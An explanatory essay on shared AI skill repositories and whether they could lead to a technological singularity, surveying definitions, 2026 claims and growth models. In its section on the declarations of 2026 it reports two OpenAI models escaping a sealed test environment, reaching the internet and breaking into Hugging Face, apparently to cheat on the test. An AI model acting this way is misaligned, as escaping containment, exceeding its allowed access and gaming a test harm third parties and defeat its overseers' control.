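# Shared AI skill repositories and the technological singularity

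## The question and the terms it needs

A shared AI skill repository is a collection of written procedures that AI agents both add to and use. AI agents are programs that carry out tasks in many steps. For example, one company's agent has to load a supplier's monthly sales file into an accounts spreadsheet. The import gives no error message, but the monthly totals are wrong. After several failed attempts, the agent finds that the import has turned the dates into plain text, so the formulas that add up each month skip those rows. The agent converts the dates back, recalculates the formulas and reopens the file to check the totals. It then writes down the procedure, with a note on when it applies, and adds it to the repository. The next day, an agent at another firm has the same problem, finds the procedure and fixes the import on its first attempt.

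A bookkeeper who learned this trick might teach it to a few colleagues before retiring, but a file describing it can easily be shared with any number of agents and kept indefinitely. A technological singularity is a supposed point at which technological change becomes too fast or too strange for present humans to follow. If millions of agents worked this way and the store kept every lesson, would the result be a singularity, lead to one, or be something else, perhaps a very good reference library?

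Small versions of such a store already exist. Mozilla.ai, a developer of open-source AI tools, built one called *cq* and explains it with an example similar to the spreadsheet. The payment service Stripe may return a success code even when the body of its response contains an error. After one agent runs into this problem, the next can look it up before writing any code. When Mozilla.ai opened a public version, *cq exchange*, any agent could read from the store, but only Mozilla.ai could add to it. Free exchange among millions of agents, with nothing lost, is still hypothetical.

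### The parts of the system

Each agent is built around a base model, a neural network that has learned from a very large body of examples to produce text and code. A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a program runs example after example through the network and adjusts the weights each time to bring the output a little closer to the desired one. Large models have billions of weights. What the network has learned about grammar, accounting or programming is spread across them, so an engineer cannot simply open the model and find the rule about dates. When training ends, the weights stay fixed until someone trains the model again, so the work an agent does one day does not change the network it uses the next.

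On its own, a base model only turns an input into an output. To make an agent, developers put the model inside a program that runs it in a loop and gives it tools, such as a web browser or the ability to edit files. The program passes the task to the model, the model produces a next step ("list the columns in this file"), and the program carries out that step and returns the result. This repeats until the task is done. Apart from its weights, the model can use only the text the program gives it, which engineers call the context. The context consists of the instructions, the results so far and any documents the program has fetched. It has a maximum length, and anything the program doesn't save from it is lost when the session ends.

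A skill is a stored, reusable procedure that helps an agent do a kind of task. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes skills as "organized folders of instructions, scripts, and resources". For the faulty import, the folder might hold a page of instructions, a short script that converts the dates and a one-line description that lets an agent match the skill to its task. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026), a skill also covers when to act, which failures to expect and how to judge that the job is complete. Another survey, *SoK* (2026), distinguishes skills from tools, plans and memories. In the spreadsheet case, the command that opens the file is a tool, the agent's list of things to try that afternoon is a plan for a single occasion, and the log of its failed attempts is a memory. The skill is the written procedure, which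 another agent can carry out.

A skill repository is a shared store where many agents add and retrieve skills. *SkillNet* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes one with more than 600,000 entries, built because agents working alone keep "reinventing the wheel". An agent first sees only names and short descriptions, and opens the full instructions when a skill fits. SkillNet also makes skills from existing code, office documents and requests that people type in, so the 600,000 entries are not all discoveries by agents.

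### Learning inside and outside the weights

After the repair, the first agent's base model is exactly what it was before. If someone deleted the procedure, the next session would start from scratch and might fail in all the same ways. The thing that changed is a file. A developer could have put the lesson into the weights instead, by training the model further on broken imports until it dealt with them unaided. *Skill-R1* (2026) makes the difference part of its definition, on which a skill stays outside the parameters, that is the weights, of the model it guides. (Some researchers also count a small set of extra weights as a skill, if an agent can load it beside an unchanged base model.)

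Each place has its advantages. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) points out that changing even a single fact in the weights takes retraining or an editing technique, and either can disturb other abilities. People can read, correct or delete a text file. However, ability in the weights carries over to many tasks without the model having to look anything up, whereas written instructions take up room in the context, and a crowded context can make a model's work worse. The paper borrows an example from the psychologist Donald Norman to explain what a file does for a model. A shopping list replaces the hard job of recalling what to buy with the easy one of reading it, without enlarging anyone's memory.

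*Trace2Skill* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much an unchanged model can gain from such a list, in an experiment close to the spreadsheet story. The researchers set aside half of 400 spreadsheet tasks for testing, and an agent attempted the other half. Other copies of the same model then went through the records of the agent's successes and failures, proposed edits to an existing skill written by people at Anthropic, and merged the edits into one folder. The lessons included recalculating formulas after every change, reopening the file to check it, storing dates as dates and not as text, and deleting rows from the bottom up so that the remaining row numbers do not shift.

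The larger of two models from Alibaba's Qwen family solved about 28% of the test tasks with no skill and about 70% with the skill improved from its own runs. The smaller model solved 19% with no skill and about 31% with the skill that the larger one had improved. So a lesson can pass from one model to another as plain text, with no change to either model's weights.

In the same experiment, however, the human-written skill, before any improvement, raised the larger model to 48% but cut the smaller one to under 10%. A skill's value therefore depends on the model that uses it.

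Some abilities may be impossible to teach through text. The best-known version of this doubt is an analogy by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) imagines a student who tries the saxophone once and is sent away at the first mistake, while the teacher writes instructions for the next student, who has never played either. Nobody learns the saxophone this way, however good the instructions become. *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, which appeared later on the same site, imagines an infinite line of students and reaches the same conclusion, that at some point the experience has to go into the brain, which for an AI system means the weights.

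The analogy doesn't quite fit the spreadsheet agent, whose base model already has the general skills and lacks only a detail about one task. *SkillClaw* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a small test consistent with this. After one round of skill writing, an agent's score on saving a report rose from 28% to 100%, because it had lacked only a procedure specific to that environment, such as where to put the file. Its score on working out deadlines, which takes more judgement, rose from 41% to 48%. There were only three such queries, so this is weak evidence. Patel made a partial exception for software engineering, where most of the work is already text. That exception matters here because a good deal of AI research is software engineering.

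Pooling what agents learn can also mean changing the network itself instead of adding files to a store. Soltoggio, Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues (2024), in *A collective AI via lifelong learning and sharing at the edge*, envision many agents that keep learning after release and share what they learn with one another, without the usual split between training a model and using it frozen. *8 Predictions* describes a hypothetical base model whose makers update it daily from millions of work sessions. An argument that holds for such a network may fail for a folder of procedures that a frozen model reads, and vice versa.

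### Feedback loops

In a feedback loop, the output of a process becomes an input to the next round. Some loops build on themselves, as when interest increases a savings balance, which then earns more interest. Others hold things steady, as when a thermostat turns the heating off in a warm room.

Ma and colleagues built a loop in which agents share and improve skills. Eight simulated users gave agents work during the day. At night, another agent read the records of that work and proposed new or revised skills, and the system tested each candidate against the version in use. It added only the candidates that did better to a shared store, which every user's agents could use the next morning. The improved skills then shaped that day's work, which produced the records for the next night.

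The test ran for six days, and the team reported scores for four kinds of task. After the first night, scores rose from 54% to 60% on social tasks, such as summarising messages, and from about 12% to 22% on creative tasks, then stayed there. Search tasks improved in two steps, from 23% to 35%, and safety tasks in a single late step, from 24% to 32%. These results show that a loop can work without speeding up, since each round can add more than the last, the same amount, or less. Eight users and six days are far too few to show whether a large loop would level off, or where.

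It also matters whether the loop improves the model itself or only its instructions. In this experiment a single model, Qwen3-Max, did the tasks, wrote the skills and judged the results, and nobody retrained it. The agents had better instructions by the sixth day, but the model that wrote them had not changed. In a longer loop, skills would help agents do AI research, the research would produce a better base model, and that model would write better skills. Each round would take longer than a night because it would include training a new model.

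### Three questions that people run together

*Is the store itself a singularity?* The answer depends partly on the word "singularity", which writers use in several incompatible senses. People disagreed publicly over the word in early 2026, when Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, drew attention. *Elon Musk warns a new social network...* (Ma, 2026) described agents there trading technical tips, such as how to automate Android phones. Musk called Moltbook "the very early stages of the singularity". Sceptics replied that people had built the agents and were directing them, as Axios' *No humans needed* (2026) reported. The two sides disagreed over what to call Moltbook as it was, not over what it might lead to. Growing without end cannot be enough to make something a singularity, because a national library that keeps every book does that too. Anyone who calls a skill repository a singularity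 has to point to some further feature, such as the pace of change or people's inability to follow it.

*Would the store cause a singularity?* A store of ordinary manuals could matter enormously if it helped agents build much better AI, but even a vast and useful store might not cause a singularity. Patel's essay makes a striking case for a large effect. Even if models do not rapidly build smarter successors, he wrote, there might be "a broadly deployed intelligence explosion". An intelligence explosion usually means a rapid rise in machine ability caused by machines designing better machines, but Patel extends the term to machines that pool their experience. In his scenario, copies of one AI would work all over the economy and combine what they learned, so that a single system was in effect learning every job at once.

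But he said models must first learn on the job as people do. He gave even odds of this happening by 2032 for office work, and he thinks passing notes from session to session falls short of it. His argument therefore supports a deeper kind of shared learning than a store of procedures, unless text can convey more than he thinks.

*Is a singularity likely at all?* This question can be asked without reference to skill repositories. Better chips or new training methods might bring about a singularity while repositories remained a minor convenience, or some obstacle might prevent one no matter how much agents shared. If no singularity can happen, no repository can cause one, but even a likely singularity might have little to do with repositories.

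Ni and colleagues' scores are good evidence that a procedure drawn from one model's work can help a second model, but they don't by themselves show that sharing skills would lead to a singularity. For that, at a minimum, such gains would also have to feed back into making better agents, and the rounds of that loop would have to come fast enough, or grow large enough, to overcome whatever slows them down.

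## What people mean by the singularity

The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a function stops having an ordinary value. A simple example is y = 1/x. When x is 0.1, y is 10, and when x is 0.001, y is 1,000. As x shrinks towards zero, y grows without limit. At zero, y has no value because division by zero is undefined.

Now let x be the number of years left until 2050. The quantity 1/x is 0.1 with ten years to go, 1 with one year to go and 365 with one day to go, and it passes every finite level before 2050 arrives. This is singular growth, and predicting it is a much stronger claim than predicting the kind of growth people usually have in mind. Something that doubles every year soon becomes enormous, but it is still finite on any date, however distant.

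In this strict sense, a singularity would be under way only if AI ability were following a curve like 1/x. Fast progress or steady doubling would not count. No physical quantity can become infinite, so a real process could follow such a curve only for a while. Most people who apply the word to technology use it more loosely, and in different ways.

### Von Neumann, Good and Vinge

The earliest known use of "singularity" for technology is in *John von Neumann*, an obituary by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958). Ulam recalled a private conversation with von Neumann, his friend, about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live, which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. The account is a single sentence in Ulam's words and doesn't mention intelligent machines.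 Just before it, Ulam quotes von Neumann worrying that people might one day lose interest in science altogether.

By this definition, any technology would count if it made it impossible for human life to continue as before, but a brilliant machine that left ordinary life unchanged would not. "Essential singularity" is also a mathematical term, which both men would have known. Near such a point, a function varies so wildly that it comes arbitrarily close to every possible value. If Ulam meant the term technically, it is a better metaphor for unpredictability than for growth.

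In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow, but whether it would is a separate argument with its own premises. Most later definitions of the singularity borrow from Good, although he never used the word for his idea.

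Good's ultraintelligent machine has to beat the best person at everything intellectual, so a machine that is only a chess champion doesn't qualify. When a program beat a grandmaster with a memorised opening trap, Good called it "a hollow victory" and suggested shuffling the pieces on the back row so that stored openings would be no help. People working closely with computers don't qualify either, though Good expected these partnerships to do the best intellectual work until such a machine arrived.

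Good also gave his machine something rather like a skill repository. He wrote that it "might as well" have a huge, slow information-retrieval system, because this would add little to the total cost. He treated this store as secondary. He thought human memory was remarkable more for how people find the right item than for how much they keep, and that the greatest mental achievements take more than memory.

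Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, applied the word "singularity" to Good's idea. In a 1983 magazine piece, partly reprinted in *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity* (Danaylov, 2012), he wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own. He compared the change that would follow to the center of a black hole, because nobody can see into either. His essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) made the term popular. In it, he called the singularity a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

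For Vinge, the essential feature of the singularity was intelligence beyond the human, whereas he thought von Neumann had still been talking about normal progress. Without such intelligence, he expected only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He also described how a world that missed the singularity might look. Hardware would level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work. Computers would be very powerful, but nothing would ever "wake up", and people would probably remember the period as a golden age.

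He was much more open-minded about how superhuman intelligence might arise. It might come from a computer, from biologically improved people, or from people joined very closely to their machines. A large computer network, together with its users, might also "wake up" as a single superhuman entity. Vinge thought the internet might be the first to reach superhuman intelligence, and he cited Usenet, an early system of online discussion groups, as evidence. He believed that computer systems of the time would have collapsed under their own complexity without the "group mind" that Usenet gave the people who maintained them.

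Those people were sharing fixes by hand, much as agents share them through a skill repository. So Vinge's definition allows a shared repository to be part of a singularity, but only if the whole network became more intelligent than people. He treated the faster spread of ideas as a sign that the singularity was approaching. He also doubted that speed alone would achieve much, and suggested that a dog's mind running very fast might never reach a single human insight, even after living the equivalent of a thousand years as a dog.

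### Kurzweil's date

In *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005) defined the singularity as a period in which technological change is so fast and so deep "that human life will be irreversibly transformed". He expected people to merge with their technology until nobody could distinguish human from machine. A single invention would not meet this definition, nor would a superintelligent computer in a sealed room. The drivers of change he listed include machines' ability to download skills from one another and pool their memories.

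He says growth rates would "remain finite, although extraordinarily large", so his singularity is not a mathematical one. Growth would look infinite only to people who had not enhanced their own minds. An exponential curve has no point where growth turns explosive, although he wrote that progress was reaching this "knee of the curve". A chart of a quantity that doubles every year shows a flat past and a steep present, whichever year it ends, and the bend moves when the chart's scale changes.

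Kurzweil based his date of 2045 on a calculation about computing power, which AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs from his book. He estimated that all living human brains together perform about 10²⁶ calculations per second. By the early 2030s, he expected $1,000 to buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second and the world to spend a trillion dollars a year on computers. A trillion dollars is a billion lots of $1,000, so each year's new computers would add at least 10²⁶ calculations per second, his estimate for all human brains combined.

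Kurzweil did not place the singularity at that point because he thought the change would still not be profound enough. His condition was that the computing capacity produced in a single year be a billion times that of all human brains. He expected this by the mid-2040s, when $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second.

AI Impacts asks why the threshold should be a billion. Machines with the combined capacity of every human brain might well transform the world in the early 2030s, so the date when they exceed that capacity a billionfold makes more sense as a date by which something dramatic should already have happened. The calculation also concerns only hardware, and a fast computer isn't intelligent without the right software. Kurzweil accepted this, but expected the software to arrive in time because knowledge of the brain was also growing exponentially.

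### "AI surpasses humans"

News reports usually define the singularity in a few words. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, explained the term in *Fortune* as artificial intelligence "that surpasses humans". It is hard to tell from this definition whether the singularity has happened, even though the wording sounds clear.

Whether AI has surpassed humans depends on which humans it is compared with and what tools they may use. Vinge noted in 1993 that chess programs could already beat almost everyone, but that is a very different standard from Good's "any man however clever". Vinge also thought that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test. If people may use AI in the comparison, their performance improves whenever the AI does.

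Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reported that OpenAI's Astra model solved or substantially advanced ten long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science in the summer of 2026. By that measure, AI had passed the best living specialists on some of their own problems, but Good's definition requires it to surpass them in every intellectual activity, including those that no benchmark covers.

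The short version is vaguest about whether the machine is being compared with people individually or collectively. Good compared it with individuals. But nobody designs an advanced chip or trains a large base model alone, and a machine cleverer than any one engineer might still build its successor more slowly than a company of several thousand people. Some researchers even hold that human intelligence is mostly collective. Machines can form groups too. A thousand agents that share every lesson might outdo a thousand people who share a few, even if each agent is no better than each person. A skill repository is more likely to matter if the comparison is between groups, because it doesn't change the base model inside each agent.

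### Yudkowsky's three schools

By 2007, people were confusing these ideas so much that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded a research institute on the risks of advanced AI, tried to separate them. Yudkowsky (2007) divided the field into three schools of thought, each with a modest core claim and a bolder one.

He named one school Accelerating Change and gave Kurzweil as its main advocate. Its core claim is that technological advances speed up further advances, so people who expect about as much change in the future as in the past will underestimate how much is coming. Its strong claim is that progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential, which forecasters can use to predict when AI will arrive.

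The Event Horizon school, which Yudkowsky associated with Vinge, is named after the boundary of a black hole, past which no outside observer can see. Its core claim is that technology will soon produce minds better than human ones, and that the future will then be stranger than most science fiction. Its strong claim is that this future is completely unpredictable. To know where the chess computer Deep Blue will move, you have to play as well as Deep Blue, and by the same reasoning nobody can foresee what a superhuman mind will do.

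Yudkowsky placed himself with Good in the Intelligence Explosion school. Its core claim is that smarter minds are better at making minds smarter, which creates a feedback loop. Its strong claim is that this loop works like a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement setting off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. Intelligence would then surge far past the human level before it ran into physical limits.

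The core claims support one another, since technology might well accelerate, produce minds better than ours and then accelerate further because of them. But the strong claims conflict. Extending today's trend in computer chips to 2099 assumes that the trend will survive the arrival of superhuman minds. Event Horizon rules out any such forecast, and Intelligence Explosion implies that progress will depart from the old curve once machines are doing the research. Those two views are also in tension, because Intelligence Explosion predicts a rapid rise until physical limits stop it, which is a forecast about what lies beyond the horizon. Yudkowsky complained that writers mashed the three views into "Singularity paste".

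The division is useful, though it fits the ideas better than the people who hold them. Danaylov puts Vinge in both the Event Horizon and the Intelligence Explosion schools, and Vinge's essay supports this, since it describes both an unknowable future and an "intellectual runaway".

The strong Event Horizon claim is also overstated. A weak chess player can't predict Deep Blue's next move but can quite safely predict that it will win. A contributor to *15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* similarly argued that ants can't follow human thought but can predict some of what people do. Kurzweil thought seeing past the singularity was hard but possible, and in the *Singularity is Near Epilogue* he compared it to physicists drawing conclusions about black holes without having been inside one.

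### The declarations of 2026

For decades these arguments were about the future, but in 2026 several technology leaders said the singularity had begun. In July, two OpenAI models escaped from a sealed environment during an internal security test, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI, apparently to cheat on the test. Days later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Elon Musk, who had said much the same in January about Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, agreed. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had used a more cautious phrase, "standing in the foothills of the singularity". In August Stripe's founders, Patrick and John Collison, announced that the world had entered the singularity on 1 January. In October Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund that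 it had begun during 2026.

People who talk about the singularity can hardly all mean the same thing. In an interview, Altman described the transition as part of one long exponential with no decisive tipping point, and in an essay the year before he argued that it would be gentle and gradual. This is the Accelerating Change view of the singularity. His remark in the same interview that "This is the moment" is rather odd on that view, because no moment on an exponential curve is special.

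Musk's reason, which Axios quotes, was that AI "is already superhuman at many things". This is the weakest form of the short version, and it falls well below Good's standard, since even a pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic. Hassabis spoke of foothills, which come before the summit, so he was claiming only that the event was close. The Collisons gave an exact date, which suggests a threshold, but their announcement doesn't identify it. Clark may have been thinking of AI's part in building AI, since Anthropic says its Claude models already help to build more powerful ones, but that is a guess. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, avoids the word and talks about "the AI exponential", which at least specifies a kind of curve.

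Axios defined the singularity as the moment machines "begin accelerating their own evolution". The word "begin" makes this definition very easy to meet, because AI had been speeding up some AI research for a while. The same article noted that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly builds stronger successors under minimal human guidance, had not yet arrived. People still chose the research goals, checked the results and ran the computing centres.

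In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that none of the speakers had defined the word, and then considered several definitions himself. If it means technology beyond human control, he argued, people can still switch the systems off, and someone at OpenAI had started the test that led to the break-in. Kurzweil's merger of people and machines has plainly not happened, and Marcus didn't think the future had become impossible to foresee. On Good's machine, he pointed to a list he had made of ten feats that an AI equal to the best humans should manage. By his count, current systems could do no more than two.

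That count is his best argument, although he made it himself in mid-2026 and such counts go out of date quickly. He was less persuasive when he pointed to companies that had laid people off because of AI and were now hiring again. Employers may rehire because AI is expensive or hard to fit into their work, so rehiring is weak evidence about whether AI can design a better AI. Marcus thought Hassabis's word "foothills" was the safer description.

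Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter took a different view in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026). They read Vinge as saying that a singularity needs a machine that exceeds human intelligence and repeatedly improves itself, and current AI does neither. The models that broke into Hugging Face did not learn from the experience because their weights stayed fixed. AI does help to write training data and code, but people start every round of training. Riemer and Peter also reject the comparison with people, arguing that there is "no single ladder" that humans and machines are both climbing, because AI beats nearly everyone at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do.

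Neither point settles the matter. Good's machine doesn't have to edit its own weights, because it only has to design a better successor, which can have new weights. The point that people start each round is stronger, but it describes how laboratories work now and doesn't limit how they could work. Good's definition also doesn't need the missing ladder, since a machine that outdid every person at every intellectual task would surpass people without anyone having to rank the tasks or add up a total score. Vinge's text is also broader than their summary of it. His list includes networks and their users, and a network can improve through what its members share while each model's weights stay fixed.

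Brian Jackson, a research director at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a singularity would involve people losing control of an AI that set its own goals and could keep itself running. The OpenAI models had been pursuing a task that people gave them, and OpenAI was able to shut them down.

### Four tests

These definitions give four conditions that people can check separately, because one can be met without the others. A machine might surpass every human and then stall because the next design was too hard. A feedback loop might run for years and still produce only finite, predictable growth. A war might make the future impossible to predict, even if AI played no part. John Smart, a futurist whom Danaylov includes, offered a similar list (machines that develop on their own, surpass people in complexity or improve almost instantly). He predicted that once one of these arrived,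 the others would soon follow, though he could be wrong.

The table omits the transformation of human life, which Ulam and Kurzweil emphasize, because it is a poor test of a singularity. Farming and electricity both permanently transformed human life, but few people would call either a singularity.

| Test | What would pass | What would not | Closest source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surpassing humans | AI outdoes every individual at every intellectual task; in a stricter version, it outdoes all people working together | Beating most people, or beating everyone at some tasks | Good; Vinge |
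| Self-reinforcing improvement | Better AI makes the next improvement larger or quicker, round after round | A loop that works but adds less each time, or one in which people supply the main improvements | Good; Yudkowsky's Intelligence Explosion |
| Loss of predictability | Well-informed people can no longer forecast even the broad results of technological change | Not knowing an AI's next move while still knowing that it will win | Vinge |
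| Singular growth | AI ability follows a curve that passes every finite level before a fixed date | Doubling at a steady rate, however fast | The mathematical sense |

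## Exponential growth, faster growth and growth without limit

Exponential growth, which is growth by a constant percentage in each period, is finite on every date, like the yearly doubling described earlier. Only singular growth becomes infinite by a particular date, so the phrase "runaway exponential growth", which people often use to describe the singularity, confuses two kinds of growth.

An exponential curve has no "knee". The physicist Theodore Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, points out that it is a straight line on a logarithmic chart, where each step up the axis multiplies the quantity by ten. Dramatic examples can make this hard to see. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, retells the story of the inventor of chess, who asked the emperor of China for one grain of rice on the first square of the board, two on the second, four on the third and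 so on. The full board needs about 18 million trillion grains, which by Kurzweil's estimate would take rice fields with twice the area of the Earth's surface. Kurzweil says the trouble starts in the second half of the board, but that is only because the debt exceeds the emperor's harvest there, and a different harvest would move the turning point. The growth follows the same rule throughout, with every square holding one grain more than all the earlier squares together.

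### The growth equation

Most recent attempts to model AI that improves AI start from a single equation, as the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*:

dA/dt = k × Aʳ

Here A is present ability, dA/dt is how fast ability is rising, and k is a constant that sets the overall pace. The returns parameter, r, describes how much present ability helps to produce more. Doubling ability doubles the speed of improvement if r is 1, raises it by only about 41% if r is 0.5, and makes it about 2.8 times as fast if r is 1.5. If r is 0, ability doesn't help, and growth follows a straight line.

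The table gives the solutions when ability starts at 1 and k is 1.

| Time (t) | r = 0.5: A = (1 + t/2)² | r = 1: A = eᵗ | r = 1.5: A = 1/(1 − t/2)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 1.99 | 4.0 | 7.3 | 40,000 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.4 | no value |
| 10 | 36 | 22,026 | no value |

Only r = 1.5 gives singular growth, because only then does an endless series of doublings fit into a finite time. When r is 1, every doubling takes 0.69 units of time, so the series takes forever. When r is 1.5, the first doubling takes 0.59 units, the next 0.41 and the next 0.29. Each takes about 71% as long as the one before, so the endless series takes exactly 2 units of time.

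Any r above 1 gives a singular date in this equation, though it may be far off. With the same starting values, the date is at time 10 when r is 1.1 and at time 100 when r is 1.01. A small error in an estimate of r can therefore move the date by decades or remove it, which is a serious problem for anyone measuring r for real AI research.

### One-off gains and lasting gains

Suppose a company's agents have an ability score of 100, which rises by 10% a year. The company then gives them a library of skills that immediately raises their score to 150, and the score goes on rising by 10% a year. After ten years it is 389, compared with 259 without the library, and after twenty years it is 1,009, compared with 673. The agents with the library stay 50% ahead. They reach each score about four years earlier than they otherwise would, and this four-year lead never grows. Economists call such a one-off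 jump a level effect.

Now suppose the library leaves the score unchanged on the first day but raises its annual growth from 10% to 20%. This is a growth effect. After one year the score is 120, below the 165 that the one-off jump would have produced. It moves ahead during the fifth year, and after twenty years it is 3,834.

A growth effect can be dangerous even if it happens only once. Ord imagines AI making research ten times as fast, so that each year brings a decade of progress at the human pace. If the original curve was exponential, the new one is also exponential but much steeper. Growth is super-exponential only if the growth rate keeps rising, so a skill repository could make agents far more useful without causing super-exponential growth.

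### Solomonoff's four years

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described how the growth rate might keep rising. He assumed that the work of human computer scientists was halving the cost of computing every four years. Once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, the number of researchers would have doubled, and the next halving would take two years. Cheaper computing would then allow more artificial scientists, who would shorten the halving time again.

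Ord gives a simpler version, in which AI does all the research and its first doubling of computing speed takes two years. The AI researchers now run twice as fast, so they need only one year for the next doubling, then half a year, then a quarter:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

The running total goes from 2 years to 3, 3.5, 3.75 and 3.875, and each step covers half the remaining distance to 4. In the model, infinitely many doublings occur by the end of the fourth year, and computing speed passes every finite level.

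Solomonoff's own equations also include money. The artificial community grows at a rate equal to yearly spending times the computing power a dollar buys, which improves in proportion to the size of the whole community, human and artificial. If each year's spending could buy the equivalent of the entire human computer science community at the starting price, the model reaches infinity after about four and a half years. With a tenth of that spending it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21 and a half. The wait grows less than fivefold when spending falls a hundredfold because the artificial community soon contributes most of the research that makes computing cheaper.

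He did not expect anything to become infinite. Infinite results usually show that equations are breaking down, he wrote, and the weak point was his assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper exponentially. Past declines in cost had required a series of radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits, and nobody could be sure of the next one. He still thought the 11-year case would plausibly produce at least hundredfold growth.

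In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the robotics researcher Hans Moravec (1999) assumed that each extra unit of knowledge multiplies the speed of computers. If people add knowledge at a steady pace, speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law, the trend for the number of transistors on a chip to double every couple of years. If computers create the knowledge at a rate proportional to their speed, the solution is 1/(1 − t), which is singular because it grows without limit as t approaches 1. Kurzweil modelled nearly the same loop, but assumed that speed rises only in proportion to knowledge, and got ordinary exponential growth. He called this assumption conservative, since real inventions often multiply one another's benefits. The outcome therefore depends on how much improvement each new piece of knowledge brings, as well as on whether computers help to design better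 computers.

### Faster than exponential, with no final date

All super-exponential growth is singular in the growth equation, but Ord shows that this comes from the equation's particular form. If the speed of improvement is A × log A instead of a power of A, the percentage growth rate is proportional to log A, which rises by the same amount each time A doubles. Growth is then super-exponential but has no singular date. Mathematicians call it double-exponential growth, because the logarithm of A itself grows exponentially.

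The difference is again how long the doublings take. In the table, A starts at 1 in the first two cases but at 2 in the last, where growth from 1 would never start because log 1 is zero.

| Doubling | Speed = A | Speed = A to the power 1.5 | Speed = A × log A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| 2nd | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 3rd | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 4th | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 10th | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
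| Total for all doublings | infinite | 2 | infinite |

The last two columns are almost identical from the second doubling to the fourth. Someone with slightly noisy data could not tell which kind of growth was under way, although only one of them reaches a singularity, at time 2. Ord concludes that, without strong assumptions about the form of the equation, no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out singular growth. Even a steadily rising growth rate doesn't guarantee a singularity. If some measure of AI rose by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and continued in this pattern, it would be about 310 times as high after a year but would never reach a singularity.

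Ord suggests that A × log A might arise, for example, if A is the number of AI researchers and each becomes a little more productive as the group grows, because they learn from one another. They could do so through a skill repository. Solomonoff expected a larger benefit. He argued that human scientists have to put their ideas into words, whereas the parts of one large machine could share everything in full detail, so multiplying the machine's capacity would multiply its scientific output by a much larger factor. But duplicated work, or ideas that get harder to find, could easily cancel such a gain, and Ord thinks this kind of equation produces double-exponential growth only under a narrow range of conditions.

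Kurzweil believed that computing was already growing this way. He found that computing speed for a given cost doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by 2001. He explained the acceleration by adding exponentially rising spending to his model. The formula he printed has time squared in the exponent, which gives slower growth than a double exponential, but his assumptions do lead to a double exponential. He made the acceleration part of a "law of accelerating returns", under which each stage of technology supplies better tools for the next. Ord notes that Kurzweil later preferred A × log A to equations that reach infinity at a particular date, because he found it "hard to explain how we could get infinite knowledge" from a finite world.

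### The time it takes to go round the loop

All these equations treat feedback as instant and continuous, but real feedback takes time. If a microphone is 30 metres from its loudspeaker, the volume climbs in steps of about a tenth of a second, because the sound takes that long to reach the microphone. A laboratory that uses one AI model to help build the next may wait months between steps. Ord calls the time for one trip around the loop the generation time, and including it changes the mathematics a good deal.

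Suppose ability, A, improves at a speed of A squared. In the continuous equation, ability that starts at 1 becomes infinite at time 1. In the step-by-step version, each round adds the square of present ability, so ability goes from 1 to 2, then 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442, but it is finite after every round. If each round takes a year, there is no date when ability becomes infinite, and a rule that gives larger gains cannot create one.

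A singular date therefore requires rounds that get shorter. Ord proves that ability has a singular date exactly when the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. If the generation times have no finite total, only finitely many rounds can finish before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so ability is still finite at that date. If the gains have a finite total, ability can never rise above a certain level. When both conditions hold, infinitely many rounds finish before a fixed date and raise ability above every level. Ord names the condition on time after Zeno, the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes include a journey divided into infinitely many ever shorter stretches.

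In Ord's version of Solomonoff's model, the singularity would arrive after four years even if each round added only a single point instead of doubling the speed.

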